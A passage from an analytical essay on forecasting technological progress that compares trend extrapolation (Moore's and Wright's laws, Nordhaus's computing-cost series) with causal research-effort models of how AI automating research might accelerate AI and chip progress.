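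This argument generalizes Tyler's objection that Moore's law is already recursive because the old rates include the effect of better tools. Chip density kept doubling while engineers moved from drawing circuits by hand to designing them with software, and an industry roadmap may have helped to maintain the pace. On this view, another improvement in tools would continue the existing trend.

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) provides the longest series for checking this. It covers 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the computers of 2006, and compares them with arithmetic by hand. It measures the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of computation. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into yearly percentage falls.

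| Period | Main technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Hand, mechanical, relays | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Transistors | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 52% | 11 months |
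| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% | 14 months |

Hanson's side can point to the middle of the table, where the rate barely changed even though transistors, a completely different device, replaced vacuum tubes. But the rate fell by more than a third in the decade after 1975, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and then more than doubled.

The first two rows are the main problem for extrapolation. A statistical search put the break at 1944, although nearby years cannot be clearly ruled out. Before the break, the fall in cost was too small to distinguish from zero in this regression. Nordhaus also compares typical machines from different periods and gets gains of about 3% a year, close to those of the economy as a whole.

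Suppose a forecaster in 1945 had used Farmer and Lafond's method to predict the cost of computing, with fifty years of data, a 3% annual decline and the volatility they found typical of technologies that improve at that speed. The median forecast for 1965 would have been a 45% fall, with a 95% band running from a 70% fall to roughly no change. By Nordhaus's estimates, the cost actually fell by a factor of more than 6,000.

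This break came from a switch to electronics, not from machines that did research, so we cannot infer from it what AI will do. But it shows that a new way of doing the work can move a technology far outside error bands based on the old way. Farmer and Lafond cite the series as a sign that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

Progress in computing has also fallen below trend. Around 2004 processors were running too hot to become much faster, so designers began to put several cores on each chip instead. A National Academies chart reproduced in Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* shows performance on a standard arithmetic test growing by more than 50% a year from 1985 to 2004, and more slowly from 2004 to 2010. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, also counted new types of chip and cloud computing, and found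 that the decline in the cost of computation slowed only from the mid-2010s. A broad measure can stay on trend for a decade after a narrow one slows, because buyers switch to whatever has become cheapest. This supports extrapolation, as long as forecasters choose the measure before they know which one will stay on trend.

Hanson acknowledged a limit to his argument. He wrote that at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Any particular new tool is therefore unlikely to do so, but AI could be the next exception, and Hanson has suggested elsewhere that the next shift in growth could shorten the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to weeks. Moore's law also survived past changes in chip engineers' tools while total research effort kept growing by about 6.7% a year, so its survival is little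 evidence about the most important case, in which the growth of effort itself changes.

### The Lucas critique in macroeconomic data

Lucas showed that fitted coefficients can change when policy changes, but whether they change enough to matter is an empirical question. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom for "super exogeneity", which in essence means that a fitted relation stays the same when the process behind its inputs changes. The relation did stay the same, and they report that many other studies had similar results. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that the apparent support for the critique came from badly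 specified models and the way they handled expectations. The support disappeared when the questionable models were discounted.

These results were puzzling because American monetary policy had clearly changed. By one estimate, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by 0.8 points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.5 points after 1987. Yet equations fitted to past data often looked stable across the two periods. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002; journal version 2005) offered an explanation based on simulated economies.

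In most of these economies, people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so the Lucas critique is true by construction. Rudebusch simulated each economy for 30 years under an early rule and 30 under a later one, fitted a standard equation that uses only past values, and tested whether its coefficients had changed between the two halves. With 5,000 runs for each combination, the test detected a change in about 6% of runs for the median combination and in 16% at most. It would detect a change in 5% of runs even if nothing had changed.

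The coefficients had changed, but by too little to notice. Rudebusch says this is because the historical changes in policy were modest and output responds only weakly to interest rates. In one version of the model, doubling that response almost doubled some of the shifts in the coefficients.

Other economists got the opposite result. Rudebusch reports that a 2001 study by Jesper Lindé found significant shifts using a different simulated economy and rules for the money supply, but he argues that this setup was less realistic. Surico and Lubik's *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2010) is harder to dismiss. Rudebusch's economies become unstable if the central bank raises interest rates by less than inflation, so he increased the early response from 0.8 to 1.1 and also scaled up the later one. Surico and Lubik instead studied an economy in which the early response is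 too weak to determine a single outcome. In their simulations, the change of policy altered both the coefficients and the size of the random errors.

The macroeconomic record therefore does not settle the matter for technology, but it suggests measuring how much the inputs change and how strongly the outcome depends on them. When inputs change modestly, the case for extrapolating is good. In the chip example, density grows by 35% a year and research effort by 6.7%. If AI raised the growth of effort to 10%, density would be about 15% above the old trend after five years and 5.4 times the old trend after twenty. If yearly shocks are as large as those in Farmer and Lafond's transistor prices, chance alone typically moves density by a factor of 1.7 over five years and 2.9 over twenty. Even after twenty years, density would therefore still be inside a 95% band around the old trend.

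That result depends on the change being small. In the earlier example where effort also grew with density to the power 0.25, chip density was doubling every month by year 20, and no band fitted to past data would have covered it. The weak response that protected monetary models also doesn't seem to hold for chips, since 1% more research effort eventually raises density by about 5%. This effect arrives slowly, so the old trend line works well for a few years but much less well for twenty.

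### Parameters that nobody has measured

Modelling research in the forecast requires values for λ, β and the feedback φ, as well as a measure of research effort that counts people, experiments and AI on one scale. Small errors in these numbers can change the forecast greatly. In the chip example, the long-run growth rate is 73% a year if φ is 0.10 and 162% if it is 0.15. At 0.20, density becomes infinite at a finite date. An economist would have to know φ to within a few hundredths to know which of these outcomes to forecast, and the history of chips contains no period in which AI did much of the research.

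Hanson raised a general form of this objection in the 2008 debate. He argued that new mechanisms and abstractions are easy to invent, so we should test them on familiar cases with plenty of data before we rely on them for a distant future. A theory of self-improving machines that applies only to machines nobody has built cannot be tested this way. The research equation does better because economists have fitted it to agriculture and semiconductors, but those fits do not estimate the feedback from AI.

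Simple models also have a practical advantage because many technology records are only 10 or 20 years long. Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one parameter to such short series often makes forecasts worse. Detailed knowledge does not guarantee accurate forecasts either. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

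A forecast can have a large error even when future inputs are known. Lafond and colleagues derived the error of a forecast from Wright's law when future production is known exactly. If production grew steadily in the past, the τ²/m term from the time-trend formula is multiplied by the square of the ratio of future to past growth. With ten yearly changes in the data and a ten-year forecast, the expected squared error is proportional to 10 + 10 = 20 if production keeps growing at its old pace. If production grows three times as fast, it is proportional to 10 + 90 = 100, so the typical error more than doubles. A forecast based on research effort would be least precise when effort speeds up, which is when people want such a forecast, because any mistake in the estimated return to research would then have a larger effect.

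A causal model may not be more stable than a fitted one. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) observed that economists had spent years looking for "deep" parameters, which would stay the same when policy changed, but had put relatively little effort into testing whether they had found any. Anyone who calls λ and β structural should test them in the same way.

This is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast from a research model, but a weaker reason to trust the extrapolated trend. Someone who extends the 35% trend is also assuming values for the unmeasured numbers, namely that effort will keep growing by 6.7% a year and that the feedback will get no stronger. The error band around the line looks narrow partly because it is calculated as if those assumptions were certain. If φ is unknown, the band should be wider, and we can't work out how much wider from hindcasts of years without AI researchers.

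## The case for putting research inputs into the forecast

A forecaster who cannot predict research effort can still estimate how much progress a given amount of it brings. The forecast then has two parts, a law relating progress to research effort and a separate projection of that effort. If AI changes how fast research effort grows, the forecaster needs to replace only the projection. Proponents of this approach accept Lucas's objection to rates per year and respond by building a causal model.

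### Measuring progress against research effort

The simplest repair is to change the horizontal axis. Take the research equation, dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β), and suppose that λ is 1. Multiplying both sides by β · A^(β−1) turns the left side into the yearly change in A^β:

d(A^β)/dt = β · R

A unit of research therefore adds the same amount to A^β in any year. If the technology started from almost nothing, it follows that

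A = constant · (cumulative research effort)^(1/β)

which is Wright's law with research in place of production. In the chip example 1/β is about 5.2, so each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies chip density by 37. Cumulative effort doubles in about ten years if effort keeps growing by 6.7% a year, and in about 15 years if effort stops growing. Density ends up 37 times higher in both cases. On this chart the two futures lie on the same line, and the industry just moves along it more slowly when effort stops growing.

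Energy economists fit a related "two-factor" curve, in which cost depends on both cumulative production and a stock of knowledge from past research. Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, estimated such curves for electricity technologies and generally found higher learning rates for research than for production. Witajewski-Baltvilks et al. (2015), in *Bending the Learning Curve*, argue that the ordinary learning curve is a reduced form of a richer model of this kind. They write that modellers can still use the ordinary curve under certain conditions, including that cost does not also affect production.

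AI violates the assumption that research inputs are exogenous. The line that relates algorithms to research effort may well still hold, but if better AI supplies more research effort, nobody can project that effort separately from the technology, and the model needs a second equation to predict it.

### Models in which AI adds to the effort

Tom Davidson built an early model with such an equation in 2023. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes AI can do more of them as effective compute grows. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company can raise it by buying chips or by finding better algorithms. The share of tasks AI can do and the compute for running AIs and experiments together determine research effort. That effort improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute and allows AI to do more of the tasks.

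Davidson estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain. With his settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting post that reviews these models, compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. The same equations with newer data give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson's readers could see which inputs to correct, whereas extending a trend line would have shown them only that its slope was wrong.

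*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, adds the rest of the economy. Automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and more research on hardware and software. Investment is set to maximize people's consumption over time, so spending on AI responds to its expected return. This is closer to what Lucas wanted than a fixed budget would be. In the basic version investors foresee the future perfectly, but in an optional extension they are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in. With its median settings *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034. It leaves out the supply of data and assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale of computation.

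The AI Futures model, which the 2025 post introduces, starts by extending METR's fitted trend in task length until AI could replace all the programmers at an AI company, a milestone the forecasters call the "automated coder". The model relates task length to effective compute instead of calendar time, so the forecast growth slows if chip purchases or hiring slow down, and accelerates if AI speeds up the research.

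In the model, AI automates coding first and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can run. Taste alone can sustain an acceleration if each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste. This is the condition φ > β from the chip example, with λ equal to 1. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this condition holds in 38% of simulations. It does not hold in the median case, where each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved.

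The same group's previous model, from the scenario *AI 2027*, shows how much the forecast depends on the research equation. It treated a lasting twofold speedup of research as a lasting doubling of software progress, which is equivalent to setting β to zero. The new model corrects this and assumes less help from AIs that cannot yet automate all coding. Together these changes delayed the predicted "superhuman coder" by about two years. Counting experimental compute as an input, projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and revising the parameters each added roughly another year. In total, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

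### Feedback across several kinds of research

AI can also help design chips, and better chips help AI research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive.

The network matters because two sectors together can sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% better software raises the yearly output of software discoveries by 0.7%, and 1% better chips raise it by a further 0.4%. Suppose the same holds for chip discoveries with the roles reversed. If only software improves, discoveries grow more slowly than the software does, so software's percentage growth rate falls. If software and chips both improve by 1%, discoveries in each sector rise by 1.1%, so both growth rates go up.

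Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth accelerates without limit if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of other research makes growth infinite within six years. The simulation assumes this automation, so it does not predict when software research might become fully automated. They also find that bottlenecks do not change the result if tasks are automated fast enough.

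Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* offers informal odds that each loop would be strong enough by itself to make AI progress accelerate once AI does the research: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The essay gives only qualitative reasons for these numbers, so they are best read as judgements.

### When the loop sustains itself

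Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop for AI algorithms with data from 2024 to 2026. Each link in the loop, from algorithms to capability to research effort and back to algorithms, has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop sustains an acceleration if

(return to research) · (elasticity of effort to capability) · (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

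The return to research is λ/β and the product of the other two elasticities is φ, so this is equivalent to the earlier condition, λφ > β, but easier to measure. The paper defines capability as e raised to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each additional point on the index multiplies capability by e.

With their numbers, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by 0.065 points. If every point adds 15% to research effort, 0.065 points add 1%. With a return to research of 1, that effort brings another 1% gain in efficiency, and the cycle repeats. If a point adds only 9%, the 1% gain leads to another of about 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the gains shrink towards zero.

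Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The value of 1 for the return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, the latter because staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled. The staff figure comes from total headcount, which grew two- to threefold a year and includes people who do no research. They leave out the compute used to run AIs that do research because there is almost no data on how much companies spend on it. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Including this compute would raise the growth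 rate of effort, which would lower the return and raise the threshold.

**From efficiency to capability.** The 6.5 is the slope of a line relating ECI scores to the natural logarithm of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that making algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same number. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is a reason to doubt this. If new algorithms help most at large scale, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute might gain much less from them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large training runs because their compute was growing, and might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

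The table shows how the threshold changes with these inputs.

| Assumption | Return to research | ECI points per unit of log efficiency | Effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 1.0 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Staff are half of research spending and only double each year | 1.2 | 6.5 | 13% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7% |
| Tenfold growth, with the slope adjusted to match the index | 2.1 | 3.8 | 12% |

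Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would reverse the conclusion, because the estimated 9% per point would then be enough. But efficiency growth and the slope are not independent. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and training compute fivefold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and a slope of 6.5 implies that the index rises 25 points a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the AI Futures model, puts the actual rise at 15 points. Matching that figure requires a slope of about 3.8, which raises the threshold back to 12%. The original values imply a rise of about 18 points a year, closer to the observed rate than 25. This check assumes that training compute has grown fivefold a year, and there is little public data on the training compute of models since 2024.

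The estimate of how much capability adds to research effort is the weakest of the three numbers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent, Claude Code, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that AI quadruples their output. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compounded increase in output of 9% per point.

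The engineers estimated their own uplift, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A twofold uplift would give about 4% per point. The engineers' answers also appeared in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the uplift and the 16 points don't measure quite the same change.

Uplift in engineering also differs from growth in research effort, which includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If effort rises with the cube root of labour, as that share would suggest, quadrupling labour increases effort by 59%, or about 3% per point. The published 9% is therefore closer to an upper limit for the period as a whole.

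That figure is also an average, and the latest points may add more uplift than the early ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If capabilities rose at 15 points a year over that period, each point added about 13%, close to the threshold. But the forecasters think Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, so capabilities probably rose by more points than that, with a smaller gain per point.

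Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain in research effort without surveys. Past studies of the tradeoff between compute for training a model and compute for running it imply that one extra ECI point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If companies divide their spending efficiently, multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AIs gives the gain in research effort. That share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15% per point. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The studies date from 2023 and concern older models, so this estimate supports their conclusion only weakly.

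### Why an acceleration could stop, or start elsewhere

All these elasticities can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI helps with only part of a training system. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, total compute falls by just under half. Overall efficiency cannot double until the other process improves too. Progress could therefore speed up sharply and then slow, and a forecaster who measured the elasticities during the fast period would predict far too much progress.

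An economic loop could have the opposite effect. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute and data, which make AI more capable. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these loops add up. At 9% per point, the loop through algorithms has a strength of about 0.6, so economic loops would need to add only about 0.4 to bring the total to 1 and start an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the strength of the economic loops.

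Published figures suggest that a loop strength of 0.4 is possible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points so far. Tenfold compute adds about 15 points, so if a company always spent the same share of its revenue on training, using ten times as much compute would raise its training budget tenfold, and this loop would have a strength of about 1 by itself. But revenue and capability both rose steadily over the same years, the same problem that makes Wright's law hard to distinguish from Moore's. Part of the revenue growth may have come from wider adoption, or from using more of the available compute to serve customers. Investors also supply most of the money that AI companies spend, so the companies' budgets depend on expectations as well as revenue.

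### When compute grows more slowly

Including research inputs can also push a forecast's predicted date later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the time-horizon trend, gives a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 39 minutes. That length had doubled every 218 days, and at that rate eight more doublings would bring it to a month of work in 4.8 years. METR also warns that limits on compute could slow the trend and that automated research could speed it up.

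Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the effect of a slowdown. They use the same research equation, with experimental compute as the only input to research. On a balanced growth path, algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute,

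growth of time horizon = h · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where h is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 stands for the direct effect of larger training runs and the λ/β for better algorithms. If h and λ/β stay the same, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, and the eight doublings take 9.6 years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported by the news site *The Information*. In these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast puts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas the simple trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*,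 a discussion of long-range trends, one speaker also expected a slowdown, with growth in training compute dropping below fivefold a year within about two years.

The forecast depends on h staying constant, and Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the compute varies. Compute spanned about four orders of magnitude across the two families. Models with ten times the compute had time horizons nearly three times as long, and a single slope fitted both families well, but the largest models gained slightly less than the line predicts. When they allowed for this flattening, the delay for a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. A small bend in the curve can therefore change the forecast substantially, and two families are too few to establish the curve's shape.

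Human researchers make less difference in this model. When staff are added as an input, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version includes AI labour, so both exclude by assumption an acceleration from software alone. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model is accurate only until such an acceleration begins.

They use the same research equation as Cunningham and colleagues, so they differ mainly over what limits research. If experiments are the limit, a thousand extra AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips. If AI researchers can get more out of each experiment, a slowdown in compute matters less. An attempt to use relative prices to estimate how well labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

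### What these models still take from past trends

Forecasters who model research still extrapolate trends. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the amount of computation a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. The AI Futures model began with METR's trend line, and its latest version can use a trend in coding uplift instead. In the simplest form of that method, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift in summer 2026 at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. This calculation does not include research effort. The full model does, but its results are similar, partly because growth in uplift stays close to exponential until AI approaches full automation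 of coding.

This agreement favors the extrapolators considerably, because while inputs grow steadily and the feedback is weak, a causal model approximately reproduces the trend line and adds several uncertain parameters. Forecasts from these models have also been unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The models have no record comparable to Farmer and Lafond's 6,391 hindcasts. In one of the few checks against events, the forecasters themselves compared AI progress with the *AI 2027* scenario and found that it has been 70% to 90% as fast.

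In line with Lucas's critique, the models do not treat a rate per year as structural, but they assume that λ and β are. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experiments into one measure of research effort so that they can apply the return estimated from past research to future research by AI. Their 15% threshold holds only if that return stays the same.

A related problem arises when the data already include AI's help. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures model attributed current progress to people alone. It therefore underestimated how fast effective compute was growing and overestimated how much each unit of effective compute had lengthened AI's time horizon. When the forecasters applied that inflated effect to growth that included AI's help, the model predicted that the automated coder would arrive too early. They dropped the assumption because AI had begun to speed up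 research noticeably.

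## Were past research inputs independent of the technology?

The objection to fitted rates assumes that the people and money behind past progress grew for reasons independent of the technology, and that AI changes this. If the assumption about the past is wrong, Moore's law has held for fifty years despite containing a feedback loop. Chips are a good test case because economists have measured the research effort behind them and the industry publishes its spending.

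### The research behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that chip research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Nobody has a headcount of chip researchers for the whole period, so in the 2017 working paper Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of graduates the industry could have hired with the money. If spending rises tenfold while graduate pay rises fivefold, research effort has doubled.

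Dividing by pay also roughly corrects for talent. Companies that expand quickly may have to hire weaker researchers, but those researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

Bloom and colleagues measured output as growth in transistor density, which they assumed was a constant 35% a year, based on a chart of transistor counts. The percentage gain in density per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Any slowdown in density growth would make this decline steeper.

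The estimated 18-fold rise in research effort depends on whose research counts. Chips accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010, so much of its later research may have had little to do with density. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's budget by the chip share of its patents, effort rose 8-fold. When they gave half weight to conglomerates and to newer makers of memory and other specialised chips, it rose 26-fold. With λ equal to 1, an 8-fold rise implies a return to research of 7.2 and a 26-fold rise implies 4.6, compared with 5.2 for the main estimate. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so gaps in the records of other early companies could also exaggerate the rise. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including companies that are no longer well known, such as Fairchild.

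They repeated the exercise for four American crops. Yields per acre grew by about 1.5% a year from 1960 to 2015, roughly doubling. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. The increases are much smaller if research on pesticides and herbicides is included, at 5-fold for corn and 1.7-fold for cotton. Cotton is the only crop for which research became more productive on this broader measure, by 1.3% a year.

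Research effort on corn seeds grew by 7.8% a year, slightly faster than effort on chips. But each 1% increase in effort came with only about a 0.2% increase in yield, compared with a 5.2% increase in density for chips. Most of this difference must come from the technologies themselves. Better chips may speed up chip research, while better corn does nothing for plant breeders, but this can explain little of the gap. If chips were inherently as hard to improve as corn, each doubling of density would have had to make researchers about 32 times as productive to produce the observed growth in density. A return to research estimated for one technology is therefore a poor guide to the return for another.

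### Is constant exponential growth the right baseline?

The economist DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, thought it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By DeLong's count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together. An early draft by Bloom and colleagues had put the number of researchers required for a doubling at 25 times that of the early 1970s, and DeLong did not find this surprising for so large a step.

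Part of this disagreement is about units. Growth of 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 multiplies density by about 3.4 million. A researcher's yearly contribution therefore fell 18-fold in percentage terms but rose about 190,000-fold in transistors per chip. Bloom and colleagues concede that their definition of an idea is a matter of convenience, and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose percentages to test the assumption, made in most recent growth models, that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth.

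In the research equation, β is zero if a constant team produces constant percentage growth, and 1 if it adds a constant number of transistors each year. With a β of 1, effort growing by 6.7% a year would have raised density by only 6.7% a year. The estimate for chips is about 0.19, so chip research became harder in percentage terms, but far more slowly than if each researcher had kept adding the same number of transistors.

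DeLong's objection has another implication for forecasting. If exponential growth is not a technology's natural state, something must have caused four decades of it, and extending the trend assumes that this cause will continue. In the chip data, the obvious candidate is exponential growth in research effort.

### Where the researchers and the money came from

Some of that growth came from outside the chip industry. More people went to college, and American research as a whole expanded. Bloom and colleagues estimate that total US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, mostly for reasons unrelated to transistors.

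But chip research grew faster than research overall. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, total American research effort rose about 1.7-fold, which is less than 3% a year. Research effort on chips grew by 6.7% a year, though the comparison is loose because that figure covers companies worldwide and a longer period. Chip companies must have drawn in a rising share of the available researchers, and they needed money to do so.

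Most of the money for chip research came from selling chips. In 2021, American chip manufacturers paid for 96% of the research they carried out, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency. Their research spending equaled 20% of their sales, compared with 5% for manufacturing as a whole.

The share of sales spent on research has also changed a lot. The industry site Design & Reuse puts it at 7–8% in the late 1970s and early 1980s, 10–12% by the early 1990s and a record 17.5% in 2008. By 2021 it had fallen to 13.1%, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest. Between 1980 and 2008, the share grew by about 3% a year. If that rate is typical of 1971 to 2014, the rising share explains a little under half of the growth in research effort, and the rest comes from sales growing faster than graduate pay.

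Both sales and the share of sales spent on research depend on the technology. Sales grew partly because people found new uses for better and cheaper chips, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that research on chips may have expanded so much because information technology is so widely useful. The share rose, according to Design & Reuse, because complex circuits and new manufacturing processes became more expensive to develop. Bloom and colleagues note that people in the industry often treat the doubling as a target, which fits the idea that Intel adjusted its spending to stay on schedule.

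Research budgets, however, do not follow sales closely from year to year. Worldwide chip revenue fell by 12% in 2019, but research spending fell by only 1%. As of 2021, research spending had fallen in only four years since the 1980s. American companies have spent more than 15% of sales on research in every year since 2001, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). The ratio rose when sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and it fell in 2020 and 2021 because sales grew faster than companies had expected. A forecaster looking one or two years ahead could treat research effort as an outside input without much harm. But over twenty years, research depends on revenue from chips that sell because of earlier research.

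AI is now changing how this loop is funded. Gartner (2026), a market research company, forecasts that worldwide chip revenue will rise by 92% in 2026, to $1.6 trillion. AI data centres account for 36.5% of that total, a share Gartner expects to exceed 53% by 2030. Memory chips, whose prices have risen steeply, account for more than four fifths of the forecast increase in 2026. Revenue from other chips is forecast to grow by 22%.

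Research spending has responded slowly to the boom in sales so far. LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, reports that American companies had sales of $425 billion in 2025 and spent $76.8 billion on research. Compared with the 2024 figures in the *Factbook*, sales rose by 34% and research by 10%, so research fell from 22% of sales to 18%. The ratio also fell in 2017 and 2018, which Semiconductor Digest attributed to a surge in memory revenue. If sales stayed high and companies eventually restored the old ratio, research budgets would grow much faster than in the past, but the boom might add little to them if memory prices fell before then.

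Chips also feed back into chip research through the tools that engineers use. Data on research spending don't capture this effect, because a workstation that runs ten times as fast as the old one but costs the same adds nothing to measured effort. The estimate of 0.19 for β therefore already includes any help from better tools. In 2021, American chip manufacturers spent $31.1 billion on research staff, while their capital spending for research included about $0.75 billion for software and about $3.2 billion for machinery and equipment. These figures don't measure how much faster the software made the engineers, but the machinery spending reflects the physical work that makes up a good part of chip research.

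### What a fitted learning rate contains

Wright's law has a similar problem, and simple algebra is enough to show what its fitted exponent contains. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, starts with a cost that falls for two separate reasons:

c(t) = c(0) · e^(−ht) · X(t)^(−b)

X is cumulative production, b is the true effect of experience on cost, and h is the yearly fall in cost from everything else, including the results of research and development, ideas from other industries, economies of scale and fundamental inventions. Nordhaus calls h exogenous, but only in the sense that it does not depend on the product's own cumulative production.

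If cumulative production grows at rate r (Nordhaus writes g), cost falls each year by

h + b · r

A forecaster who fits Wright's law divides this rate by r, because the law attributes the whole decline to experience. The result is

fitted exponent = b + h/r

Sahal's identity is the special case in which experience has no effect at all and b is zero.

Suppose that outside progress reduces cost by 3% a year, that the true exponent b is 0.1 and that cumulative production grows by 10% a year. Cost then falls by 3% + 1% = 4% a year, and the fitted exponent is 0.4, four times the true value. The fit will look excellent as long as the rates of outside progress and production growth stay the same. Now suppose that AI takes over much of the research and raises the rate of outside progress to 12% a year, while production keeps growing by 10%. The fitted law still forecasts a fall of 0.4 × 10% = 4%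 a year, but in the model cost falls by 12% + 1% = 13%. After ten years, a product that initially cost $1.00 would cost 67 cents under the fitted law and 27 cents under the model.

The same exponent makes forecasts too optimistic if production speeds up instead. Suppose a subsidy raises r from 10% to 20% and h stays at 3%. Wright's law then forecasts that costs will fall 8% a year, but the model gives 5%. Nordhaus was mainly concerned about this kind of error, because climate modelers often use learning curves to choose which energy technologies to support. An overestimated exponent makes early production look like a better investment than it is.

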